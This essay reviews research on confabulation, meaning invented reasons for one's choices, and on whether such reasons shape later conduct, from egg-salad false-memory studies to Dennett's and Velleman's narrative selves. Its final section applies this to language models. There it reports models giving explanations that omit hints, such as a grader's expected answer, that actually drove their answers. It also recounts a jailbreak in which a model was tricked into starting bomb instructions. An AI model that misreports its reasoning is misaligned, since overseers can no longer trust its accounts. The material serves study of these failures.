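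The pooled analysis also shares a weakness with the comparison of believers and non-believers in Maastricht. People who are inclined to go off a food may also be inclined to accept a story about it, so their belief could appear to cause a change that it did not. Altering the belief itself avoids this problem. Wang, Otgaar and colleagues (2019), in *The Consequences of Implicit and Explicit Beliefs on Food Preferences*, tried this with another version of the egg-salad story. Of 161 students, 66 developed a false memory of the illness. The experimenters told a random half of these 66 that the illness had never happened, and 17 of those 33 stopped believing in it, although many still had vivid images of it.

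Students who believed in the illness liked egg salad less than those who did not (d = 0.58), whether or not they had any memory of it. They also liked boiled eggs less, but not pasta or salad in general. They did not say they were significantly less willing to order egg salad on toast in a restaurant, and nobody measured what they ate. Wang and colleagues also lost much of the benefit of random assignment because they grouped students by their stated belief at the end, not by whether they had heard the truth. Almost half of those who heard the truth went on believing, and they may have had the strongest feelings about eggs. Comparing everyone who heard the truth with everyone who did not would have given a smaller but more trustworthy difference.

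Together, the food experiments show that people act on false beliefs about their own past. But someone who believes "Egg salad made me ill" has a practical reason to choose the ham, and the belief need not change how they see themselves. A label such as "tidy" gives no such reason, so any effect it has on conduct is more likely to depend on how people see themselves.

### Children who were called tidy

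Miller, Brickman and Bolen (1975), in *Attribution versus persuasion as a means for modifying behavior*, tried to stop American fifth graders, aged about ten, from littering. They repeatedly told one group of children that they were neat and tidy, told a second group just as often that they should be, and left a control group alone. The children who were called tidy improved considerably more than those who were urged to be tidy. They also increased their use of the wastebasket more than the control group did, according to the caption of Macmillan's *Effect of attribution compared with persuasion*, a textbook figure based on the experiment. The final tests came several weeks after the first.

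The children were given the label regardless of how tidy they were, so it was presumably false for some of them when they first heard it, and they acted on it anyway. This makes the study a fairly direct test of whether an invented account of oneself guides later action, although the researchers did not need to know which children they were describing wrongly.

Telling people what to do can provoke them into doing the opposite, which might have made the label look more effective than it was. Reich and Robertson (1979), in *Reactance and Norm Appeal in Anti-Littering Messages*, found such a reaction in three experiments with 390 children at the snack stands of public swimming pools. Children littered more after messages that ordered them not to litter than after messages that appealed to what people generally think is right. This reaction may account for some of the gap between the children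 labelled tidy and those who were lectured, but it cannot explain why the labelled children also did better than children who had heard nothing.

Praise is harder to rule out as an explanation. "You are neat and tidy" is a compliment, and children may keep a classroom clean to earn more compliments, whatever they think of themselves. The litter experiment had no comparison group that was praised as warmly for something else. Social pressure could also explain the result. If a whole class is told that it is tidy, a boy who drops a wrapper can expect disapproving looks from classmates who now think their class doesn't litter.

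In a second experiment by Miller and colleagues, second graders who repeatedly heard that they were good at maths improved their scores more than the others did. A child can pick up a wrapper just to please a teacher, but to get more sums right she must also work harder or worry less. Simple politeness is therefore a less likely explanation, though a child might work harder to please the teacher rather than because she now thinks she is good at maths. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to ask the children what they thought of themselves, then observe them when the teachers who had praised them could not find out what they did.

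### Voting and being a voter

The best-known attempt to get the same effect from a much smaller intervention was a set of experiments on voting, published in 2011. Christopher Bryan and colleagues gave people in the United States a short survey just before they could vote. Half answered questions about how important it was to them "to vote", and half answered the same questions about "being a voter". According to public records, turnout was higher among those asked about "being a voter", by far more than campaigners can usually expect from a single contact.

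The idea was that a noun turns voting from a chore into a way of being a certain kind of person. The two surveys were otherwise alike, so contact with researchers or a reminder of the date could not explain the difference. Official records also avoid the problem of people falsely claiming to have voted. In these respects the design was better than the litter experiment's. But its samples were small, and a very large effect from a small sample is often an overestimate.

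In 2016, Alan Gerber and colleagues published a much larger field test, with thousands of people in primary elections in several states. The noun raised turnout no more than the verb did. Bryan, Gregory Walton and Carol Dweck replied that the test was unfair because they had expected the wording to work when people wanted to see themselves as voters, as they might before an important general election, and few people feel that way about a low-profile congressional primary. Gerber's group then ran another experiment, designed to be closer to the original conditions, and again found no advantage for the noun. Bryan and other colleagues later reanalysed the data from the 2016 test and argued that its negative result depended on how Gerber's team had chosen to analyse them.

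It is reasonable to reply that the effect depends on the kind of election, since nobody would expect the word "voter" to appeal equally to everyone. But if the wording works only in certain elections, among people who already find the role attractive, it is not a dependable way to change conduct. This reply is also much more convincing when researchers state the conditions before they see the results. On present evidence, a change of wording in a short survey probably has little or no effect on turnout.

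None of this is strong evidence against the litter experiment. The children were told repeatedly that they were tidy, but the survey respondents were never told that they were voters. They were invited to become voters by voting the next day, and both lifelong voters and people who had never voted could accept that invitation without believing anything false about themselves.

### Explaining one's taste before choosing

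In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) asked people for an account of themselves, rather than supplying one, and then let them act on it. They showed 43 female students five posters, a Monet, a Van Gogh and three humorous ones, such as a cat on a rope captioned "Gimme a Break". Half of the women wrote about why they liked or disliked each poster, and the others about why they had chosen their university course. After rating the posters, each woman could choose one to take home. She chose alone, from rolled-up copies, so that the experimenter would not know which she had taken.

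Of the women who had written about their studies, 20 of 21 took one of the two paintings, compared with 14 of the 22 who had explained their taste. About 25 days later, another experimenter telephoned to ask whether the women still had the poster, had hung it up and meant to keep it, how much they liked it, and what they would sell it for. Those who had explained their taste were less satisfied (p = 0.02). On the day they chose their posters, they had liked them as much as the other women liked theirs, so the difference appeared later.

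Wilson and colleagues explain the result by arguing that some reasons are easier to put into words than others. A student may enjoy a Monet but, when she tries to say why, find that the colours are dull and the subject is a haystack. She can easily say what is funny about a poster of a cat on a rope. The women who gave reasons listed about twice as many for liking the humorous posters as for disliking them, although women who gave no reasons hardly ever chose one. Their ratings then closely followed their reasons, with an average correlation of 0.93. On this account, the reasons faded once the poster was on the wall, the earlier taste returned, and a woman who had chosen a humorous poster did not much like it.

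If so, an account of oneself can influence a real choice within minutes without changing what a person wants in the long run. With the egg salad, by contrast, those who believed the story avoided the food for months. The lack of lasting change also counts somewhat against the conclusion Strandberg and colleagues drew from their altered political answers, that people who explain an answer become more attached to it.

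Women who gave reasons and still took a painting were also less satisfied than those who took a painting without giving reasons, with average scores of −0.10 and 0.23 on a scale where the overall average is 0. This fits poorly with the explanation that regret came from having switched to a humorous poster. Perhaps some of these women had switched from the Van Gogh to the Monet, or perhaps analyzing a picture makes it a little less enjoyable, whichever one a person takes home. The data cannot settle this, because only six women who had given reasons and taken a humorous poster remained in the follow-up.

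A more serious alternative explanation is that the women's accounts of themselves had no effect. To write about why she likes a poster, a woman has to look at it closely and notice things she would otherwise have missed, and these may change her mind without any thought about her own taste. The design does not exclude this, because the women who wrote about their studies did not look at the posters in this way. Wilson and Schooler's earlier paper, *Thinking too much* (1991), makes this explanation quite plausible. They had some students analyse their reasons for preferring certain university courses and had others rate every feature of every course without giving reasons. Both exercises changed which courses students chose.

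No one showed that the reasons were false, either. Wilson and colleagues infer this from the preferences of the women who gave no reasons. That is good evidence about the group but, as with the stocking survey, it cannot identify which individuals were wrong. The effect was strongest among women who had taken few art courses. They may have had less idea why they liked a painting, or less practice in describing one.

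### Drawing conclusions from what one has done

Two well-known lines of research test whether the inferences Bem described affect what people do next. They test the effect of false accounts less directly, because the behaviour people draw conclusions from really happened and only their conclusions can be mistaken.

One line of research began in 1966, when Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser reported that people who have agreed to a small request become more likely to agree to a large one, which they called the foot-in-the-door effect. In their second experiment, a caller asked householders in California either to put a small sign about safe driving in a window or to sign a petition. About two weeks later, someone else asked to put a large, ugly sign saying "Drive Carefully" on their front lawn. Few householders agreed if nobody had called on them before. Many more agreed if they had already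 done the small favour, and most did if that favour had been displaying the small driving sign.

Signing a petition about keeping California beautiful also made people more likely to accept the big sign, even though the petition was on a different subject and a different person had brought it. Freedman and Fraser suggested that the signers had come to see themselves as people who cooperate with good causes. Someone who signs because it is easier than arguing with a stranger, and later concludes that she is public-spirited, would have confabulated in Bortolotti's sense.

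Using a second caller mostly rules out personal obligation to the first, but other explanations remain. People who have found one request harmless may be less wary of the next, whatever they think of their own character. Nobody put up the large signs, so the experiment measured only whether people agreed to them. Later reviews found a considerably smaller effect. In 1983, Arthur Beaman and colleagues combined the first fifteen years of research and found a small average effect, with many experiments showing no effect or the opposite one. In a 1999 review, Jerry Burger concluded that several processes are at work and that some of them make people less willing to help a second time.

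In *Modifying socially-conscious behavior*, Carol Scott (1977) reports a field experiment based on self-perception theory. The foot-in-the-door technique worked, but the results gave the theory only modest support. The foot-in-the-door effect is generally difficult to use as evidence for the theory because it shows that doing one thing can lead to doing another, and self-inference is one of several ways that could happen.

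The other line of research, on overjustification, is about whether a reward makes people less inclined to do something they already enjoy. Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett tested this in 1973 with nursery-school children who liked drawing with felt-tip pens. They promised some of the children a certificate for drawing, gave others the same certificate as a surprise afterwards, and gave the rest nothing. A week or two later, observers watched the children in free play, with the pens set out and no certificates on offer. Those who had drawn for a promised certificate spent about half as long drawing as the others.

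This is the best kind of conduct to measure, because the children were doing as they pleased and did not know that it mattered. Researchers also knew from watching them before the experiment that they liked drawing. If a child concluded from the certificate that she did not like drawing, she was wrong about herself, and her mistake changed how she spent her morning. The surprise certificates rule out the possibilities that prizes in general put children off and that the children had drawn enough for one week.

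However, nobody asked the children what they had concluded, and it is doubtful that children of that age reason this way. A promised reward may instead make drawing feel like a chore, or leave a child disappointed when the next drawing earns nothing, and either could happen without her forming any view of herself.

Reviewers have disagreed about how general the effect is. Judy Cameron and David Pierce combined the available experiments in 1994 and concluded that rewards do not, on the whole, reduce people's interest in a task. Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan published a larger analysis in 1999 and concluded that tangible rewards do reduce interest when people expect them. They objected that the earlier review had mixed interesting tasks with boring ones, where rewards had little interest to reduce. In a further analysis in 2001, Cameron and her colleagues still denied that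 rewards do general harm, but they found that interest fell when the task was enjoyable and people expected a tangible reward that depended little on how well they did.

Those are almost exactly the conditions of the 1973 experiment, so both sides now accept the relevant result. They disagree about how often teachers and employers create such conditions. Both also found that praise tends to increase interest. A simple version of discounting would not predict this, because praise is an outside reason for acting too. Perhaps praise also leads a person to conclude something about her ability, which would make it similar to the labels in the maths experiment.

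### When an account is most likely to affect conduct

The evidence is strongest when the account is specific and concerns one easy action. A false account of an illness led people to eat less peach yogurt but did not change how many crackers they ate. Acting on the belief was easy because other food was available. No experiment of this kind shows a false account leading people to do something expensive, frightening or unpopular.

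An account also seems to have more effect when people have little to check it against. Few adults can remember what they ate at five, so a profile that a laboratory presents confidently may be the best information they have. Similarly, giving reasons had the most effect on women who had studied little art, and Chaiken and Baldwin's questionnaires changed how people saw themselves only if those people had no settled view of themselves as environmentalists.

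The account has to be about the person, and the person has to absorb it. Learning that strangers had been ill did not change how people ate. The children heard their label repeatedly, and the students who learned of their own illness spent several minutes imagining it, whereas the voters only read a noun in a survey. No experiment has varied the amount of repetition or imagining while keeping the account the same, so this difference may not explain why some interventions worked and others did not.

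The best evidence that accounts of oneself change conduct comes from studies in which other people supplied the account. Experimenters supplied the accounts of illness, and adults told the children that they were tidy. When people produced their own reasons, as with the posters, doing so clearly affected their choice, but the new preference did not last, and closer attention to the pictures could explain the effect. The experiment proposed earlier for altered political answers would better test whether people's own accounts guide later action if it ended, weeks later, with a real choice about something they care about instead of a questionnaire.

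## How a false account of the past can become true of the future

No experiment has yet shown that the reasons people invent for themselves guide what they do later. There is, however, a philosophical argument that such reasons can do so:

1. A person's account of why she acted misreports the cause.
2. She accepts the account as true of herself.
3. People act partly so as to fit what they accept about themselves.
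4. So the account affects her later conduct.
5. So an account can be invented and still affect what a person does.

A shopper might pick a pair of stockings because of where it lies on the table but believe she picked it for its knit. A month later, she might pass over a cheaper pair and look for the same knit because she now thinks of herself as someone who cares about it.

Premise 1 isn't needed to reach step 4. If premise 3 is true, an accurate account would affect her shopping in the same way. Premise 1 makes the conclusion one about invented accounts, and the experiments with swapped faces show that people invent at least some of the reasons they give.

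Premise 2 is less certain, because people can say something about themselves without coming to see themselves that way. In a student thesis, *'Give me a reason to make it my own'*, people received false feedback about their performance on a computer task. They adopted an invented reason for their performance that an article had offered them. The thesis found no evidence that this reason became part of how they saw themselves, though one thesis can't settle the matter.

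We also need to say what it means to accept an account. If it meant only being ready to act on the account, premise 3 would be true by definition, but nobody could tell whether premise 2 was true of the shopper until she went shopping again. We therefore need evidence of her acceptance other than the behavior it is supposed to explain, such as her giving a friend the same reason a week later.

Step 3 also does not lead directly to step 4. "I took this pair for its knit" is about one purchase, and it affects her next one only if she concludes something general from it, such as that she likes a fine knit. People may do this without noticing. The man who said "I like earrings" made the general claim directly.

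Philosophers disagree most about premise 3. Its wording, that people try to match their picture of themselves, is stronger than the argument needs. The students who avoided egg salad were presumably trying not to get sick, rather than trying to match a picture of themselves. It would be enough if people acted partly on what they accept about themselves, whatever their motive.

### A robot that writes its own story

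Dennett (1992), in *The Self as a Center of Narrative Gravity*, compares a self to an object's centre of gravity. A lamp's centre of gravity has no mass or colour, and nobody will find it by taking the lamp apart. Still, it makes sense to say that the lamp stays upright because its centre of gravity is low. Dennett thinks a self is a similar abstraction. The brain produces a stream of talk about what "I" did and why, and the self is the character this talk is about.

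Herman Melville invented Ishmael, but Dennett argues that a fictional self doesn't need a real self to invent it. He imagines a computer that prints a novel beginning "Call me Gilbert" and telling Gilbert's life story. The computer is not conscious and has no idea what it is doing, so no self invented Gilbert. Dennett then gives the computer wheels and a camera, and the story starts to match what happens to the robot. If you hit the robot with a baseball bat, the story soon has someone who looks like you hitting Gilbert. If you let it out of a closet after it calls for help, it sends you a thank-you note signed "Gilbert". Dennett thinks that human brains work in much the same way, and that all of us confabulate at times.

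Dennett adds that inventing a story can settle questions that had no answer before. John Updike wrote several novels about a man called Rabbit Angstrom. If readers asked what Rabbit had been like as a young basketball player, Updike could not look it up. He would have to write another book, which would make Rabbit a more definite character. Dennett says people's selves become more definite in the same way. Perhaps, then, the man in the face experiment neither liked nor disliked earrings until someone asked him why he had chosen that photograph.

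Lynne Rudder Baker objects in *Making sense of ourselves* (2016) that it is implausible to treat selves as characters that brains generate, and that Dennett hides the difficulty by using the word "us" ambiguously. Dennett replies in *Artifactual selves* that an abstraction need not be an illusion. Poems and dollars are not made of any material, though they depend on material things. The argument about invented accounts doesn't depend on who is right, because a story is something physical, on paper or in a brain, and can have effects even if its hero does not exist.

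In Dennett's description, what happens to the robot affects what it writes, but not the reverse. Velleman (2020) argues in *Self to Self* that what the robot says would also affect what it does. A robot clever enough to thank us for opening the closet could also warn us beforehand, "I'm going into the closet." It had better then go in, or we might look for it in the wrong place. A well-designed robot would therefore tend to do what it said it would.

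Velleman imagines that one program would send Gilbert to the supply closet for batteries, while another would send him to the library to get a book for a professor. A third program, the narrator, writes the story. Gilbert's tendency to act out the story is too weak to override an urgent need, but it can determine what he does when two needs are nearly equal.

The narrator's announcement can change where Gilbert goes only if it adds more than the difference in strength between his two motives. In an example with invented numbers, his need for batteries has a strength of 5, the professor's request has a strength of 4, and announcing a trip adds 2 to the motive for it. Without the narrator, Gilbert goes to the closet. If the narrator writes "I'm heading for the library", the motive for that trip rises to 6 and Gilbert goes to the library. If the batteries are nearly flat and his need for new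 ones has a strength of 9, he goes to the closet whatever the narrator writes.

Velleman accepts that people have similar limits. Someone who says "I'm leaving" and stays at his desk suffers from weakness of will, and someone who was bound to leave anyway would have gone without saying so. If only ten people in a hundred are close enough to the balance point for an account of themselves to change what they do, an experiment would find a small average effect, even though the account was decisive for those ten.

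The narrator also tries to keep the story coherent. Once it has written that Gilbert is stuck in the closet and getting frightened, "I'm breaking down the door" fits better as the next line than "I think I'll back up my hard disk". Writing "I'm frightened" therefore makes Gilbert more likely to break down the door, although the line doesn't mention that action. The argument needs this kind of influence because an account of why someone acted seldom includes what she will do next.

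Velleman concludes that we invent ourselves and really are the characters we invent. The sentence "I'm heading for the library" is invented, since the narrator could have written something else, but it is also true, because writing it helps cause Gilbert to go there.

A small addition to the example also covers mistaken accounts of the past. Suppose that a sticking wheel once sent Gilbert to the library. The narrator, which has no information about wheels, wrote that Gilbert went because it likes to help professors. The next time the two pulls are almost equal, another trip to the library fits the story better, so Gilbert goes. The explanation of the first trip remains false, but it helped cause the second. If this keeps happening, "Gilbert likes to help professors" will become a fair description of the robot.

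Velleman turns to social psychology for evidence that people are at all like this. He reports that people who predict they will vote turn out at a higher rate than average, but this alone proves little, since people who mean to vote are also more likely to say so. He also cites experiments in which researchers led people to misinterpret their own feelings. People who felt anxious in unfamiliar company behaved less shyly if they had been led to blame the anxiety on something other than shyness. These experiments are more useful because the researchers changed how people explained their feelings. But they don't show that people want to fit a picture of themselves. Someone who blames her racing heart on strong coffee has less reason to leave a party, whether or not she cares about being consistent.

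A wish to be consistent would not always be good for people. In 1945 the psychologist Prescott Lecky, whom Velleman quotes, described pupils who did well in other subjects but could not learn to spell despite years of extra lessons. Lecky thought such a pupil had at some point accepted the suggestion that he was a poor speller and now misspelled words to stay true to himself, which was also why he refused to steal. Velleman thinks Lecky overstated his case but hopes he was broadly right. A pupil who expects to fail may instead pay less attention, without wishing to remain a poor speller.

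### Living up to an invented reason

Saying what someone believes or wants is sometimes closer to mindshaping, which is changing a mind to fit a description of it, than to mindreading, which is trying to work out what is already there and is how philosophers have usually treated it. For example, a father who tells his son "you don't want to hit your sister" may know that the boy does want to. *Self-Interpretation as First-Person Mindshaping* (Strijbos and de Bruin, 2015) defends premise 3 by arguing that people can shape their own minds in this way too.

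They contrast this with the view of the philosopher Peter Carruthers, who holds that we know our own minds by applying to ourselves the ability we use to read other people's minds. On this view, all self-knowledge is interpretation, and confabulation happens when the ordinary process gets the wrong answer. Carruthers's view makes premise 2 easier to believe, because a mistaken interpretation comes from the same process as a correct one and may seem just as true. It neither supports nor undermines premise 3, because interpreting ourselves might not affect what we do, just as a football commentator interprets a match without affecting the score.

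The philosopher Victoria McGeer argues that people have special authority about their own beliefs and desires because they can make what they say about them true. She calls this "maker's knowledge". A cook has something like it when she knows there is salt in the soup because she put it there.

Making a statement about oneself true usually takes more than sincerity. Strijbos and de Bruin describe a parent who repeatedly concludes, after honest reflection, that time with the children matters more than promotion, but keeps working late. After a while, the other parent stops listening to these conclusions and wants to see a change of habits. McGeer's account allows for this, since people can use what they have said about themselves as a reminder, or arrange their surroundings to make their words easier to live up to.

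These everyday methods make it more plausible that an account of oneself can affect conduct. They also show that the effect depends on the person remembering the account and caring about living up to it. Strijbos and de Bruin point to patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder, who make up reasons that they cannot live up to. These patients don't realise that they are ill, so they don't keep a journal or ask other people to help them remember. In a later paper, de Bruin and Strijbos suggest that confabulation matters both because it gets the causes wrong and because it fails to regulate what a person does next. Such a failure may occur in those patients, but it can't be part of the definition of confabulation here, because the question is whether invented reasons affect later conduct.

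Strijbos and de Bruin also imagine one of Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers living up to her mistaken claim that she chose a pair of stockings for its knit. From then on she buys only that knit and recommends it to her friends. Strijbos and de Bruin argue that she has made it true that she prefers the knit, and that we should now take her word for it. This seems right about her later preferences. They also tentatively suggest that she did choose the first pair because she favoured the knit after all. That goes too far, because they began by assuming that the pair's position determined her choice, and nothing she buys afterwards can change that.

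The example also has another possible explanation. The shopper says she first noticed the beautiful knit during the survey and remembered it whenever she needed new stockings. Noticing the knit might have changed her taste even if nobody had asked her to explain her choice, as may have happened with the posters.

### Why people might adopt their own inventions

It seems odd that people believe and act on the reasons they invent if those reasons are so often wrong. In *Rationalization is rational*, the psychologist Fiery Cushman (2020) offers an evolutionary explanation. In Cushman's account, a person who rationalizes acts first, then makes up the beliefs and desires that would have made the action rational, and often adopts them.

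Cushman's simplest example is an infant who crawls to the edge of a drop and pulls back by instinct. The infant does not yet believe that heights are dangerous or want to avoid falling. If it concludes from its own movement that heights are dangerous, it has explained its action wrongly but gained a true belief that will be useful elsewhere. Cushman calls this a useful fiction. He distinguishes rationalization from the process in Bem's theory, in which people try to work out why they acted, because he thinks rationalization creates beliefs and desires that were not there before.

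Instinct, habit and social custom influence what people do, often for the better, so Cushman argues that reasons made up to fit our actions will on average be worth having. Rationalizing would be a bad habit if people acted only for good reasons or by mistake. For example, someone who wants a cookie and knows the cookies are in the kitchen, but walks into the living room, should turn round. She would gain nothing by deciding she had never wanted one.

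His theory also suggests when invented reasons will not be useful. A driver who has taken the same road home for years may have picked up the habit from many evenings of traffic, so a reason he invents for preferring that road may be useful. But the position of a pair of stockings on a table carries no information about the stockings, nor does a card trick about which face someone finds attractive. People could still act on the reasons they invent in these cases, but those reasons would be no better than guesses.

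Other researchers have challenged several parts of this theory. Stafford's main objection is the title of his paper, *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated*. This is a fair criticism of at least some of Cushman's evidence, because Cushman relies partly on Brehm's method, which has the flaw that Chen and Risen found. But Cushman also cites Sharot's experiment with holiday destinations, which avoids that flaw.

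In *The rationale of rationalization*, Veit, Dewhurst, Dennett and colleagues (2020) broadly accept the idea of a useful fiction but find it unclear whether Cushman thinks beliefs and desires are real. This matters for premise 3 because if "she believes that she likes this knit" is only a convenient way of describing how she shops, then her belief cannot explain her shopping.

Critics also doubt that rationalization is right on average. It may work well in situations like those in which it evolved and badly in many others. It may even have evolved for a different reason. People who live up to the reasons they give are easier to predict, which makes them better partners. An invented reason could then be useful even if it was false, as long as the person stuck to it. This explanation would support premise 3 more directly than Cushman's own does, but so far it is only a plausible evolutionary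 story.

### Testing the argument on harder cases

Many invented reasons are probably too trivial to last. A man on a train says he took an aisle seat to stretch his legs, when in fact he followed the person in front of him. He believes this when he says it, but an hour later he has forgotten the exchange, so it can't guide him the next time he catches a train. Velleman thinks that people tell themselves many such short stories, about a meal or a phone call, without ever fitting them into the story of their lives. To affect the next relevant choice, an account has to last until then or leave behind something that does. If the man booked aisle seats for the rest of the year before he forgot his remark, it would still affect where he sat in November, but through the bookings rather than through any belief about himself.

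Other reasons last only because nobody has corrected them. Suppose someone tells the stocking shopper about the effect of position, and she accepts that it explains her choice. She may stop looking for the knit, which would suggest that her mistaken belief had been guiding her. Or she may say that she has come to like the knit anyway and keep buying it, in which case her taste no longer depends on the account that produced it. Either way, the account may have affected what she did, so a reason can guide action even if the person would readily give it up. Experiments offer some support for both outcomes. The evidence for the first comes from students who learned that the egg-salad story was false, and the weaker evidence for the second comes from people who learned that they had never chosen certain faces.

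An account can also change what someone does without premise 3 being true. Suppose a tablet reverses a man's answer about free homework help. He explains the false answer by saying that the scheme would cost too much, and he later votes against it at a council meeting. If the same argument from a stranger would have persuaded him just as well, he is acting on a belief about the scheme's cost, not a belief about himself. Step 4 is then true because his account affected his conduct, but its truth doesn't depend on premise 3. This is self-persuasion, which may also have occurred in the experiments by Strandberg and colleagues. It would show that invented reasons can affect what people do, but not that they have this effect as accounts of oneself.

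An invented reason might sometimes help a person more than the truth would. Suppose a woman joins a running club because a colleague she likes is a member. She doesn't realise this and says she joined for her health. When the colleague moves away, the real cause is gone, but the reason she invented still applies and may keep her running.

Bortolotti's work on the costs and benefits of everyday confabulation helps explain why. People who confabulate usually can't offer a better explanation, so they would otherwise offer none. Bortolotti argues that even a poorly grounded explanation helps people see themselves as competent and largely coherent, and that an accurate one would often do this less well. For example, a shopper would gain little confidence in her own judgement from learning that she chose an item because it was on the right.

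She also thinks confabulation has a drawback, because one poorly grounded explanation often leads to other poorly grounded beliefs. The company director who wrongly believes she hired Tim for his greater experience may conclude that she always judges candidates on merit and that nobody needs to check her next appointment. An invented reason could therefore help her keep a biased habit as easily as it helps the runner keep a healthy one.

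Bortolotti's argument is mainly about how people see themselves, so it supports the argument about conduct only if premise 3 is true. Even then, any flattering explanation might have worked, because feeling competent could make the runner more persistent in general. Researchers could test this by comparing people who say they run for their health with people who give an equally flattering reason that has nothing to do with running in November, such as having wanted to try something new.

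### What the argument proves

Step 5 is only a claim about what is possible, so one coherent example, such as the robot with the sticking wheel, is enough to support it. We therefore cannot infer that a reason has no effect on later conduct just because someone made it up after the fact. The students who avoided peach yogurt are close to a real example, but they did not invent the account themselves.

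The argument cannot establish how often people's invented reasons last until the next relevant choice, or how much weight they then add to one option. Velleman admits that his reasons for wanting to believe in a motive like Lecky's are philosophical, not empirical. He looked for empirical support in an essay first published in 2000, starting with experiments on cognitive dissonance. He wrote that researchers had replicated the result of the one-dollar experiment hundreds if not thousands of times. The replication attempt in 39 laboratories has since weakened that part of his evidence.

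## What the comparison with language models requires

Suppose someone asks a chatbot which of two vacuum cleaners to buy. It recommends the one at the top of the list, and would have recommended whichever came first, but it explains that this one has the longer warranty. Later it recommends a washing machine to the same person, and again picks the one with the longer warranty. It seems to have done what the stocking shopper did when she went on buying the same knit. The human findings apply to the chatbot only if four things are true:

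1. The explanation misreports how the first recommendation arose.
2. The explanation is still available when the model compares washing machines.
3. The model treats the explanation as being about itself, as if it had said "I put reliability first", and not only as a fact about vacuum cleaners or a clue to what the customer wants.
4. The explanation changes the later recommendation more than the same words from another source would.

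If only the first two are true, the remark about warranties is ordinary text that may influence the text after it.

### Whether models misreport how they reached an answer

Researchers can partly trace the calculation that produces a model's answer. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Anthropic did this with its own model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as it added 36 and 59. One route through the network estimated the rough size of the sum, another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing them. The tracing captures only a fraction of the calculation, even for short questions, so it may have missed something.

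Most tests instead supply a cause, as the card trick does, and check whether the explanation mentions it. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an early test of this kind, which Miles Turpin and colleagues published in 2023. They showed models example questions in which the correct answer always came first. The models then favoured the first option in new questions, but generally gave other reasons for their choices, much as the shoppers had cited the fabric.

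Later tests used reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Chen and colleagues (2025) put hints in multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its working 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

Young extended this test to twelve models with publicly available weights. Each model answered 498 questions, once without a hint and once with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to that answer, and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether the working acknowledged the hint. Young also checked for acknowledgment by searching for telltale phrases and having three other models vote on unclear cases. The table omits a hint that only reordered the options, because it rarely changed an answer.

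| What the hint told the model | Answers switched | Acknowledged (Claude Sonnet 4) | Acknowledged (second method) |
|---|---|---|---|
| You chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question gives this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
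| Someone found this answer through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The two methods' results differ by more than 40 percentage points for the professor hint, and Young did not have people check either method. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged about 75% of the hints that influenced it, nearly twice the rate that Chen and colleagues found. Young thinks this is partly because the hints were more explicit and the standard for what counted as acknowledgement was looser. Each model was also given each hinted question only once, so some answers may have changed by chance. These rates are therefore rough, but by either method the working did not acknowledge the hint in at least a sixth of cases.

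A model may leave the hint out of its final answer without confabulating. By a simple keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in their working about 87.5% of the time, but in their final answers only 28.6% of the time. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. A person who thinks "the professor says B" and then gives some other reason aloud is being evasive, but she knows why she chose B. The working does not always show why a model chose its answer, either. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a companion study, cites evidence that models sometimes settle on an answer early and then keep producing reasoning for it.

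A model explains its answer in a separate calculation, which starts from the answer it has already given. As *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out, this calculation might use the real cause of the answer without naming it, or might never use it, and the explanation could read the same either way. The hint tests can therefore show that an explanation is incomplete, but not that the model made it up from the answer alone.

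There is also good evidence that models' explanations contain real information. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who might have heart disease. Other models saw the tested model's answer to one case and predicted its answer to the other. They made 11% to 37% fewer mistakes when they could also read the tested model's explanation. Explanations written by a different model that had given the same answer helped less.

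However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled every predictor. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it drove straight and four women if it swerved. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose to drive straight, explaining that it would avoid intervening because the same number of people would die either way. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

Models therefore misreport how they reach some of their answers, but not all. To test whether an invented explanation affects later behaviour, researchers first have to show that the particular explanation was wrong, as swapping the photographs did for some of the reasons people gave.

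### How an explanation reaches a later decision

GPT-5.2 answered the two versions of the dilemma separately, so its principle was not in the context window when it chose to swerve. We can't tell whether it would have kept to the principle if the earlier answer had been there. The same limit applies to *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), in which six recent models tried to identify a teenager's writing and then explained their mistakes. DeepSeek V4 gave the most self-critical explanations, using some form of the word "stereotype" in 68 of 114, yet it was also the most biased. Each session started afresh, so this result does not show that the model failed to learn from its explanations.

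People usually remember something of what they have said, though the memory can fade or change. One way a model can retain an explanation is as text in its context window. The exact wording remains available for as long as the text stays there, so the model does not misremember it the way the students in the face experiment misremembered their choices.

Some chatbots also store notes and insert them into later conversations. A stored note is more like a diary than a memory, because it has an effect only if the software puts it in the context window. An explanation can affect later conversations without such a reminder only if a developer fine-tunes the model on it.

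Zakharova argues in *Missing the Subject* that a chat history is an external record that the model rereads at each step. It does not supply the connected memories, beliefs and desires that link a person's past to her present. Models and people do differ in this way, but an explanation can affect a model's next output without such connections, because it is part of the input.

Anthropic traced a case in which a model's own text influenced what it wrote next. A user tricked Claude into spelling "bomb" from the first letters of other words, and the model began to give instructions for making one. Parts of the network that promote grammatical and consistent text kept the reply going, and the model refused only after it finished the sentence. This process doesn't require the model to have a belief about itself. The chatbot in the shopping example might likewise mention warranties again because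 the word is already in the conversation, or because the customer didn't object to it.

### Whether it matters whose words they are

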